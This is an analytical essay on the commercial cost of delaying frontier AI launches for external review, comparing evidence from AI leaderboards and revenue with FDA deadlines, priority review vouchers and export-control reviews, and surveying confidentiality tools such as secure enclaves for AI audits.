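Developers don't publish their estimates of what delays cost them, but outsiders can observe how quickly rivals catch up, how loyal customers are, and what happened to some of the models that companies held back in 2026.

### How long a model stays in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

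If a lead is equally likely to end on any day, and half of all leads end within 49 days, the chance that a lead ends within t days is 1 − 0.5^(t/49). That is about 18% for 14 days, 35% for 30 days and 72% for 90 days, the three review lengths discussed in the negotiation over the federal order. By this measure, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 roughly halved the chance that a better model would appear while a developer waited.

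The formula's assumption that a lead has a constant chance of ending is crude. It implies that 28% of leads should last longer than 90 days, or four or five of the 16 that had ended by June 2026. Only two did, o1-mini's at 96 days and o1's at 98. Leads seem to end more regularly than the formula assumes, so the risk is probably below 18% for a 14-day delay and above 72% for a 90-day delay.

The figures also include cases in which a company overtook its own model. The lead changed six times between GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and June 2026, based on the scores and dates in Epoch AI's table of models.

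| Date | New leader | Model it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) |

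In four of the six cases, OpenAI replaced its own model. A developer holding back a finished model has to worry only about its rivals. If rivals account for a third of the changes, the chance that one of them takes the lead is lower, at about 6% within 14 days, 13% within 30 days and 35% within 90 days.

However, these lower figures leave out some rival models that would have taken the lead if OpenAI had not launched its own. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, but Anthropic launched it on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The chance of losing the lead to a rival during a 30-day delay is probably between 13% and 35%.

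Some of these changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount, even one well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, didn't take the lead because it scored 161.0 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, but that difference is too small to show reliably which model was better.

### Whether customers follow the best model

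A developer can fall behind on an index without losing customers. None of the six new leaders in the table came from Anthropic. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in the share of businesses paying for its models, 34.4% to 32.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The figures come from Ramp, a payments company that can see what its mostly American business customers buy.

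*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studies switching more closely, using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach hundreds of models from different companies through one interface. It follows the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers took up all three quickly, and the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks.

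Most of that use doesn't seem to have come from rivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew customers away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Fradkin saw no obvious fall in the use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. Neither Gemini launch visibly reduced demand for the models he compared it with. If this is typical, a developer that launches a few weeks after a rival keeps most of its existing customers, though it may miss new ones.

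Customers kept paying for Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was cheaper and apparently better. Gemini cost less than half as much per unit of input and scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, a strong brand, or better integration with coding tools.

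Three launches are a small sample, and another event in the same weeks could have affected demand. The free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had usage limits, which may have kept customers from moving to it fully. The data also leave out ChatGPT and other companies' own apps, and much of the use on OpenRouter is for programming and role-play.

A larger analysis gives more reason to think that delaying a launch hurts developers. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, covers 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. It groups customers by when they first used a model and measures how many keep using it. Some groups stay even after newer models come out. The study calls these groups "foundational cohorts" and argues that they form when a model is the first to handle a particular job. For one model, only the group that started at its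 launch, in July 2024, stayed this way.

If that is right, how much a developer loses from a delay depends on the model. A developer with a slightly better chatbot loses little by waiting three weeks, but a developer whose model is the first to do some valuable job could lose long-term customers if a rival launches one that does the same job during the wait. The retention data can't quite establish this, because customers may have stayed with a model that suited them and might have chosen it even if it had launched second.

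Most OpenRouter customers don't stay with one AI provider for long. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records of millions of anonymous accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. Among accounts that tried one of five large providers for the first time, 41% to 58% used it again within twelve weeks, depending on the provider. Only 6.4% (Meta) to 12.8% (Anthropic) were still active in the twelfth week. About 70% of all accounts had used at least two providers.

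Borri and colleagues also measured how often the top ten models and companies by customer spending kept their places, averaged over the last 90 days of their data.

| Time later | Models still in the top ten | Companies still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 92% |
| 8 weeks | 50% | 87% |
| 12 weeks | 35% | 80% |

Individual models drop out of the top ten quickly, but the companies behind them mostly stay. A leading company that launches one model late can probably recover with that model or the next. The table gives less reason to expect the same of a small developer not yet in the top ten.

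OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Even there, only 36% of applications used two or more models in the most recent month. A large business that has built one model into its software probably switches less often. That would help a late developer keep its existing customers but make lost ones harder to win back. But Anthropic quadrupled its share of Ramp's businesses in a year, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian wrote that newcomers can disrupt market leaders "in a matter of months".

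### A rough price for a month's delay

Public figures allow a crude estimate of the sales Anthropic would forgo by launching a top model late. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that Fable 5, in its first month back on sale, accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, Fable 5 would bring in about $21 million a day.

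Anthropic would still earn most of that money if it launched late, because many customers would keep using its older models, as Fradkin's results suggest. The last column below assumes that it keeps nine tenths, which is only a guess to show how much substitution matters.

| Length of delay | Sales of the new model forgone | Net loss if older models keep nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $290 million | $29 million |
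| 30 days | $620 million | $62 million |
| 90 days | $1.9 billion | $190 million |

Even the lower figures are much larger than an auditor's fee. One day of delay would cost Anthropic about $2 million, more than three times the highest cost estimate for the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

But revenue lost during the wait may matter less than revenue lost afterwards. If a 30-day delay permanently cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, the company would lose $168 million every quarter, well over twice the net loss from the wait itself. A developer could therefore reasonably fear a short delay even if it thought the chance of permanently losing customers was small.

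These figures are probably accurate only to within a factor of several. Ramp's sample for Fable 5 leans towards technology companies and covers purchases of tokens, while Anthropic also sells subscriptions. Customers had also had little time to adopt the model. A cheaper flagship might sell more. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made up 23% of business spending on OpenAI's models, twice Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's.

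### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days; IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* gives 19.

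Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 is the closest case to an imposed review of a finished model, and it lasted no longer than the 30 days in the federal order. It was more disruptive than a review before launch would have been, because some customers had already started using the model.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have lost many business customers because of the suspension. In July, the month after it began, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, while OpenAI's share rose 0.23 points to 39.7%, according to Ramp Economics Lab. Some businesses may have left Anthropic over the suspension, but more joined than left.

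However, the share of businesses that pay a developer anything is a coarse measure, because a company that moves most of its work to OpenAI but keeps one Claude subscription still counts as an Anthropic customer. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, also cited Ramp's data and reported in August that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending. Both reports can be right, since Anthropic could attract more customers while existing ones spent more elsewhere.

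Fable 5 itself sold less than Ramp expected. In its first month back it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. At first glance this looks like the price of the suspension, but Fable 5 had several other disadvantages:

- It cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which Ramp considers the main reason.
- Subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it at first. From 8 July they had to pay for each use, as Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported.
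- It returned with a new filter that could block legitimate requests, according to Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.
- Anthropic's prospectus discusses problems with how the company retains data from Fable 5's users, which thezvi counts among the reasons for Anthropic's difficulties that quarter.

The filter may have done more damage than the lost weeks. A benchmarking group called BridgeMind claimed that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return, because the filter kept passing tasks to an older model. IBTimes UK notes that nobody had independently verified the claim. If it is even partly true, customers came back to a noticeably worse product. An audit that leads to new safeguards could make a model worse in the same way, and a shorter review wouldn't prevent that.

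Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face similar restrictions in the future and that they could cause "significant reputational harm". The company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so the warning doesn't show how much the June suspension cost. Reuters reports no figure for lost sales.

A better test would compare Fable 5's customers with similar customers of other models, day by day, before and after the suspension. OpenRouter's records could support such a study, but Fradkin's data end in April 2025 and Borri and colleagues' data end in April 2026.

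### Launches that companies staged, restricted or shelved

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a milder delay the same summer. The Trump administration asked the company to give the model first to a short list of trusted partners, and officials would approve access "customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came from the government's cyber and science policy offices and led to the two-week restricted rollout that De Mooy cited.

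The two-week delay doesn't seem to have prevented a successful launch. Businesses adopted GPT-5.6 Sol quickly, and it accounted for 25% of OpenAI tokens in the first weeks after the restricted period. In July, Fable 5 brought in only about three quarters as much business spending. OpenAI's share of businesses grew slowly that month, but Ramp says adoption of the company's models had been slowing for months. The delay may also have hurt OpenAI less than usual because Fable 5, its closest rival's model, was still off the market when the government made its request.

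In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skill had prompted the federal order. It released a model of comparable standing, Fable 5, to the general public about two months later. The cost of this delay is hard to isolate because the selected organisations could still use Mythos Preview, and the publicity may have attracted customers to Anthropic's other models. The later part of the restriction may also not have been Anthropic's choice, since the White House reportedly blocked wider access.

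OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. It had planned to release the model the following month. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up only an improvement to its flagship. No public figures show how many sales it expected from the newer model.

These choices show that developers will accept delays much longer than the few days or weeks outside testers usually get, but not that the competitive loss from delay is small. In the two-firm example, a large benefit b can outweigh even a large competitive loss D. A developer that believes its model could help criminals break into computer networks has a large b, since an attack could bring lawsuits and government action. It might hold back that model despite a large loss, yet refuse three weeks of routine testing that it expects to find nothing. These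 delays are also a biased sample, because developers choose to wait when waiting looks better than launching.

### Why revenue grew while the best model was restricted

Anthropic's revenue rose sharply during the months when few customers could use its strongest model. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, as thezvi reports, first-half revenue divides roughly as follows.

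| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Change from previous quarter | Access to Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | Not calculated | Mythos Preview not yet announced |
| Second | About $11.6 billion | About +145% | Mythos Preview restricted; Fable 5 on sale for a few days in June |
| Third | $16.8 billion | +45% | Fable 5 on sale from about 1 July, with limits |

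Anthropic's revenue growth was fastest in the quarter when it restricted Mythos Preview, and slowed after Fable 5 came back. This doesn't mean that restricting a model increases sales. Customers could still buy two other models that Anthropic launched in the second quarter, Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. Revenue might have grown faster that spring if Mythos had been on general sale. In the third quarter Anthropic's rivals improved, and thezvi blames the slowdown mostly on the quality of Anthropic's models in practice.

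The simplest reading is that a delay costs a company little if it has several good products. The July figures from Ramp fit this, as does Fradkin's finding that customers moved from one Claude model to the next. But a developer that has only one strong model, or that is behind its competitors, can't rely on older products in the same way. Anthropic's experience is therefore weak evidence of what a delay would cost xAI or a smaller company.

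Another possibility is that Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway. A company that already sells all its computing capacity gains less from launching a new model, because serving that model's users leaves less capacity for users of its other models. Mehta reported that Anthropic would restore Fable 5 to its subscription plans when capacity allowed. Hindustan Times reported that the company has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business, with the full capacity due in December 2026.

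A shortage of computing power would temporarily reduce the cost of a short delay. Once the new capacity arrives, Anthropic will have to find customers for it, and a missed month of sales will be harder to make up. Demand may also be weakening. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that business spending on AI rose only 1.65% in October. If delay cost Anthropic little in the spring because capacity was short, the company will probably resist reviews more strongly in 2027.

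However, scarce capacity doesn't explain the weak sales of Fable 5 very well. Businesses could buy the model by the token in July, and Ramp thinks most decided it wasn't worth the price. But Anthropic might have set the price high partly to ration limited capacity, so the shortage could still have reduced sales indirectly.

Developers may also care more about who controls a delay than how long it lasts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the chair of its safety committee says the company met the committee's two requests for delay without pushback. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview but lists government restrictions as a business risk. These cases are suggestive, but OpenAI also agreed to the staged release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked.

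Control over the release date has commercial value. A developer that holds back a model by choice can release it the day a rival launches something better, while a developer in the middle of a fixed review has to wait. The 13% to 35% chance of losing the lead during a 30-day delay is therefore a bigger problem for the developer under review. A company could delay a launch by two months out of its own caution and still object to a 30-day outside review for purely competitive reasons.

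## Evidence from industries where secrecy is already protected by law

An outside review of an AI system usually puts secrets at risk and delays release, so it is hard to tell which of the two developers object to. In some older industries the law restricts what a reviewer may reveal, so companies have less reason to fear leaks. If they still argue over how long a review takes, or pay to shorten it, delay must matter to them apart from secrecy.

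US drug approval is the best example. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results and manufacturing details. Federal law makes it a crime for the agency's staff to reveal trade secrets from these files. The company has usually patented the drug too, which makes the molecule public but stops rivals from copying it.

### How drug companies bought review deadlines

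Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) recall in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the agency's critics complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how slowly it approved the others. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees, which the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and in return the FDA would aim to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or treat a disease that has none, and 12 months for standard ones. A 1997 law cut the standard deadline to 10 months.

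No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, but missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although some of that growth may have come before the fees began.

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The 2001 average still exceeded the 10-month deadline, probably because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back to the company for more work, and the total then includes the second attempt. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority status more than doubled after 1992, and new fast routes to approval opened in the same period. So we can't say how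 much the deadlines, the extra staff and these routes each contributed to the improvement.

Drug companies agreed to pay a new fee for faster FDA decisions, even though the deal didn't let them show the agency any less. This suggests that they cared a good deal about time. But unlike AI developers, who can still refuse to show an evaluator anything, drug companies had to show the FDA their files, so time was one of the few things left to bargain over.

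### The price of four months

Priority review vouchers show more directly what companies will pay for speed. The FDA awards a voucher to a company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease. The company can use the voucher to shorten another drug's review from the usual 10 months to six, or sell it to another company. The buyer gives the FDA the same application with or without the voucher, so it is paying to save about four months, not for extra secrecy.

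Companies announced three sales of priority review vouchers in the first four months of 2026 (BioSpace, 2026; Salgaller, 2026, *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*; Fierce Pharma, *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*).

| Seller | Announced | Price | Price per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz Pharmaceuticals | January 2026 | $200 million | $50 million |
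| Fortress Biotech and Cyprium Therapeutics | February 2026 | $205 million | $51 million |
| Rocket Pharmaceuticals | April 2026 | $180 million | $45 million |

The prices come to $1.5 million to $1.7 million per day saved. Scarcity may have raised the first price, because the voucher programme had lapsed and Congress hadn't yet renewed it. President Trump signed the renewal on 3 February, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). But BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reported in April that vouchers still sold for more than $150 million.

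A voucher speeds up the decision but doesn't guarantee approval. Unless buyers are certain of approval, they must therefore value four months of actual sales at more than they paid for the voucher.

Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, instead estimated the cost of delay from sales. In *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, they divided the total sales of each of 645 drugs launched since 2000 by the number of days it had been on the market. They estimated that a day of delay loses about $800,000 in sales, and that each extra day of running a clinical trial costs about $40,000. An article in Applied Clinical Trials on the same research gives $500,000 for lost sales, so the estimate is uncertain by at least $300,000.

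Both figures are far below the $4 million to $5 million a day that the industry had quoted since the 1990s. That number came from dividing a typical blockbuster's expected annual sales by 365. Smith and colleagues also found that average daily sales have been falling by $80,000 to $100,000 a year, and note that newer drugs tend to treat narrower groups of patients. The old figure lasted for decades partly because nobody had checked it, which is a reason to be careful with AI companies' claims about what a delay costs.

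At $800,000 a day, four months of sales are worth about $97 million, roughly half the price of a voucher. Both estimates could be right, because a company would use a voucher on a drug it expects to sell well, and the median heart drug in the Tufts data sold $1.4 million a day. Launching earlier can also add months of sales at the end of a patent, when a successful drug may sell much more than its lifetime average. A buyer may also want to reach the market before a competitor, a benefit that average sales don't measure.

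### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggesting that the FDA's deadlines had made its decisions worse. They compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, and looked for serious safety problems that emerged later.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the differences between its data and the study's weren't small. He also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs it approves at other times are an unusual group, and comparing the others with them could mislead.

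Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged mistakes and published new figures that July, but said the FDA's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, compared with 5% for other drugs. A problem counted as severe if the FDA added a "black box" warning, its strongest, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons.

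Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, and a 5% rate would have given about four, so the result depends on roughly nine drugs. Misdating a few approvals could change it noticeably.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and dealt with timing and safety separately. For timing, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, approval of a priority drug was eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came at month 12 under the first deadline and at month 10 after the deadline was moved to month 10.

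This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions, and Throckmorton's remark is consistent with it. The evidence on safety comes from a smaller sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, controlling for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, how many treatments already existed and how many drugs the company had already brought to market.

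| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times as high | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high | Yes |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 times as high | No |

Safety alerts were also more common for the drugs approved just before a deadline. One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so the FDA would decide on them late with or without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by also comparing the near-deadline drugs with similar ones that reached the same stage of review before 1992, and got much the same results.

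In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed the new study. They said it contained clear data errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations, and that after they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had already taken part in the 2008 dispute. Those who defend the FDA's decisions have a stake in the answer, as does a researcher who has published the same conclusion twice. I think the effect on safety is plausible but unproven.

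### What the drug deadlines suggest for fixed review periods

Carpenter and colleagues give a reason to expect hurried decisions that holds whether or not their safety figures are right. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty follows quickly. A poor decision may take years to come to light, if ever, and the damage to the agency's reputation is uncertain. A reviewer therefore has reason to finish on time even when another month would help.

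They also used records of the FDA's advisory committees to look for the stage of review where rushing does the most harm. Their evidence, which they consider suggestive, points to the end, when the agency and the company settle the label warnings and the plan for managing risks. Shortening a review may therefore do little damage to the early tests but a lot to decisions about how to respond to the results. In AI, that late stage includes checking whether a developer's fix works. A fixed review period would need to reserve some days for this, or it could end just as the evaluator finds something worth fixing.

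The penalty for a late review matters as much as the length of the review. An evaluator that loses funding for lateness is likely to hurry, but without a penalty it may let the deadline slip, and developers would then have little reason to trust the deadline. The FDA received money for more reviewers along with its deadlines. A government that copied only the deadlines would get quicker decisions without any added capacity to make them.

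Carpenter and colleagues accept that the drug deadlines could still do more good than harm, since patients can also suffer while they wait for a useful drug. But they suggest that the deadlines had a downside that patient groups and perhaps drug companies hadn't expected. A company that wins a faster review also bears some of the cost if the review misses a danger and the drug has to come off the market.

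### Races among structural biologists

Scientists racing to publish also have to choose between speed and care, and nobody outside the team inspects their work in progress. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Their results go into the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that records when each team made progress and scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores measure how carefully a team worked, separately from how important its protein was.

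Hill and Stein measured each protein's importance by predicting how often others would cite its structure. They based the prediction on facts scientists would have known before anyone solved the structure, such as the protein's type and how many papers mentioned it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams working on more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be racing another team, though races were still uncommon (the difference was 4 percentage points). These teams finished more than two months sooner, and their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

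The results barely changed after allowing for the possibility that important proteins are more complex and so harder to solve. Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups that aim to solve a wide range of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams'. If difficulty explained why more important structures are of lower quality, the drop in quality should be just as large in these groups' work, but it was smaller.

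In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists were told to expect on a project. Those told to expect more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers may not match what people do, but these agree with the data on finished structures.

Skipping quality checks of one's own work doesn't protect a secret, so the biologists must have skipped them to save time. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o, which its own staff ran, is similar. The biologists had much less money at stake than an AI developer, but the danger of losing the race still made them less careful.

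Scientists hurry even though losing a race to publish doesn't hurt them very much. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that winners get more attention, but that teams beaten to a result are only 2.6% less likely to publish. AI companies may likewise hurry even if, as the OpenRouter data suggest, a developer that launches second keeps most of its customers.

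Later teams made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A developer can also improve an AI model after launch, but it can't undo harm that the first version has caused.

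### Encryption products that ship after 30 days

US export rules for encryption limit reviews in a different way. For some products, the company must submit a classification request describing the product to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. An official at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request. Export law limits what the government may disclose from these filings.

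For one group of encryption products, BIS's *License Exception ENC* allows a company to export to a list of allied countries as soon as it files a classification request. The company must wait 30 days before exporting to most other countries, excluding those under the strictest US controls, but can then ship even if the classification is still pending.

An encryption company can therefore ship its product after 30 days however slow the reviewer is, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. This gives the drug company a stronger reason to answer the agency's questions quickly. A 30-day AI review that ended in automatic permission would have the same weakness as the encryption review, because a developer worried about its secrets could reveal as little as possible until time ran out.

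The government has also reduced the number of products that have to wait. A 2010 rule let companies export most mass-market encryption products as soon as they had registered with BIS, provided they filed a report each year. BIS has since dropped the registration requirement. Companies must still submit classification requests for a few categories, including equipment for running networks, source code that isn't public and products customised for governments, according to BIS.

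The 2010 change reduced delay and also how much exporters had to reveal, since a registration and a yearly report disclosed less than a technical review did. We therefore can't tell from it which of the two mattered more to exporters. But it shows that a government can keep a waiting period for the products that worry it most and still let the others ship at once.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

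A patent stops competitors from copying a drug that launches late, though they may have a different drug for the same disease. AI developers rely much more on secrecy and on staying ahead, and neither protects them for a fixed period. Patents also make delay expensive, because they keep running during the review and each lost month can mean one less month of protected sales. US law gives back some of that time, but not always all.

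Drugs also stay on the market far longer than AI models stay in the lead. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites data showing that a successful drug takes about 10.5 years from first human trials to approval. The regulatory stage takes 1.3 of those years, or about 12%. By contrast, a 30-day review would have taken 41% of the 73 days between the launches of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A voucher saves four months, more than twice the seven weeks that a leading AI model typically stays in the lead.

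Every company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs the FDA's approval. None can get ahead of its rivals by skipping the review, which removes much of the competitive loss D in the earlier two-firm example. AI developers have no such assurance while review is voluntary. (A voucher brings some of the competition back, since its buyer moves faster while others wait the usual 10 months.)

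These differences mostly suggest that a month's delay does more competitive damage in AI than in medicine. However, a company can't sell a drug that is stuck in review and may have no older product for the same patients, whereas an AI developer's customers can keep using its previous model. We therefore can't use the voucher prices to estimate what a month is worth to an AI company, but they do show that companies will sometimes pay a lot to save time even when the law protects their secrets and every rival faces the same kind of review.

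Legal protection for secrets may also work less well in AI. Someone who steals an AI model can run it the same day, whereas someone who steals a drug company's files still can't sell the drug in the United States without FDA approval, and would probably infringe a patent by trying. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* explains that the FDA mostly works from reports of trials the company has already run, while an AI evaluator usually needs to use the unreleased product itself. The threat of prosecution may be enough for a drug company, but an AI developer could reasonably want a technical barrier as well.

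## Whether confidentiality tools shorten an audit

The main technical tools for protecting confidential information during an audit are secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and controlled remote access, and a few developers have tried them. These tools make confidentiality easier to maintain, but they shorten an audit only if protecting secrets takes up many of its days and the tools add fewer days than they save.

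### How the tools work

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also contains secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and uses them to sign a record of exactly which software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

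1. One side rents and starts the enclave, and both check the signed record against the software they agreed on.
2. Each side can upload a dummy version of its material, so that the other can write code that will work with the real thing.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its test questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reads and approves the code that the other wants to run.
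5. The enclave runs the tests, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

If the code itself contains trade secrets, its owner can black out parts of it. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Both sides still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together to spy on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also mentions several known attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects of the computation.

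A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of data that ties the developer to one set of model weights without disclosing them. When the model answers a test question, the developer computes a proof that those weights produced that answer. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights, and so knows that the developer didn't substitute a safer model for the test. But the developer still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof.

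With controlled remote access, the developer keeps the model or dataset on its own servers. An outsider submits code, the developer approves it, and only the results leave the servers. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, used such a system to let outsiders query a non-public training dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists Anthropic and UK AISI among the organisations that have worked with OpenMined's software.

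In an ordinary black-box test, the model stays on the developer's servers, but the developer can read the evaluator's test questions. An enclave therefore mainly protects the evaluator. It would do more for the developer if the evaluator wanted white-box access, which could otherwise expose the weights.

### What the pilots measured

In 2024, OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tested an enclave using public stand-ins for their secrets. The model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and the test data were five rows from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties, all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the computation and run it. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The 28-minute total excludes the earlier work of setting up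 each party's servers and opening its firewalls.

Schnabl and colleagues built a version that ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave itself caused little of that slowdown, since the compressed model produced only 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of processor cores outside it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU version could have an overhead as small as fivefold.

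In the largest pilot so far, both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside groups had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models in an enclave with a single GPU. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The 2024 trial had not protected any real confidential material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

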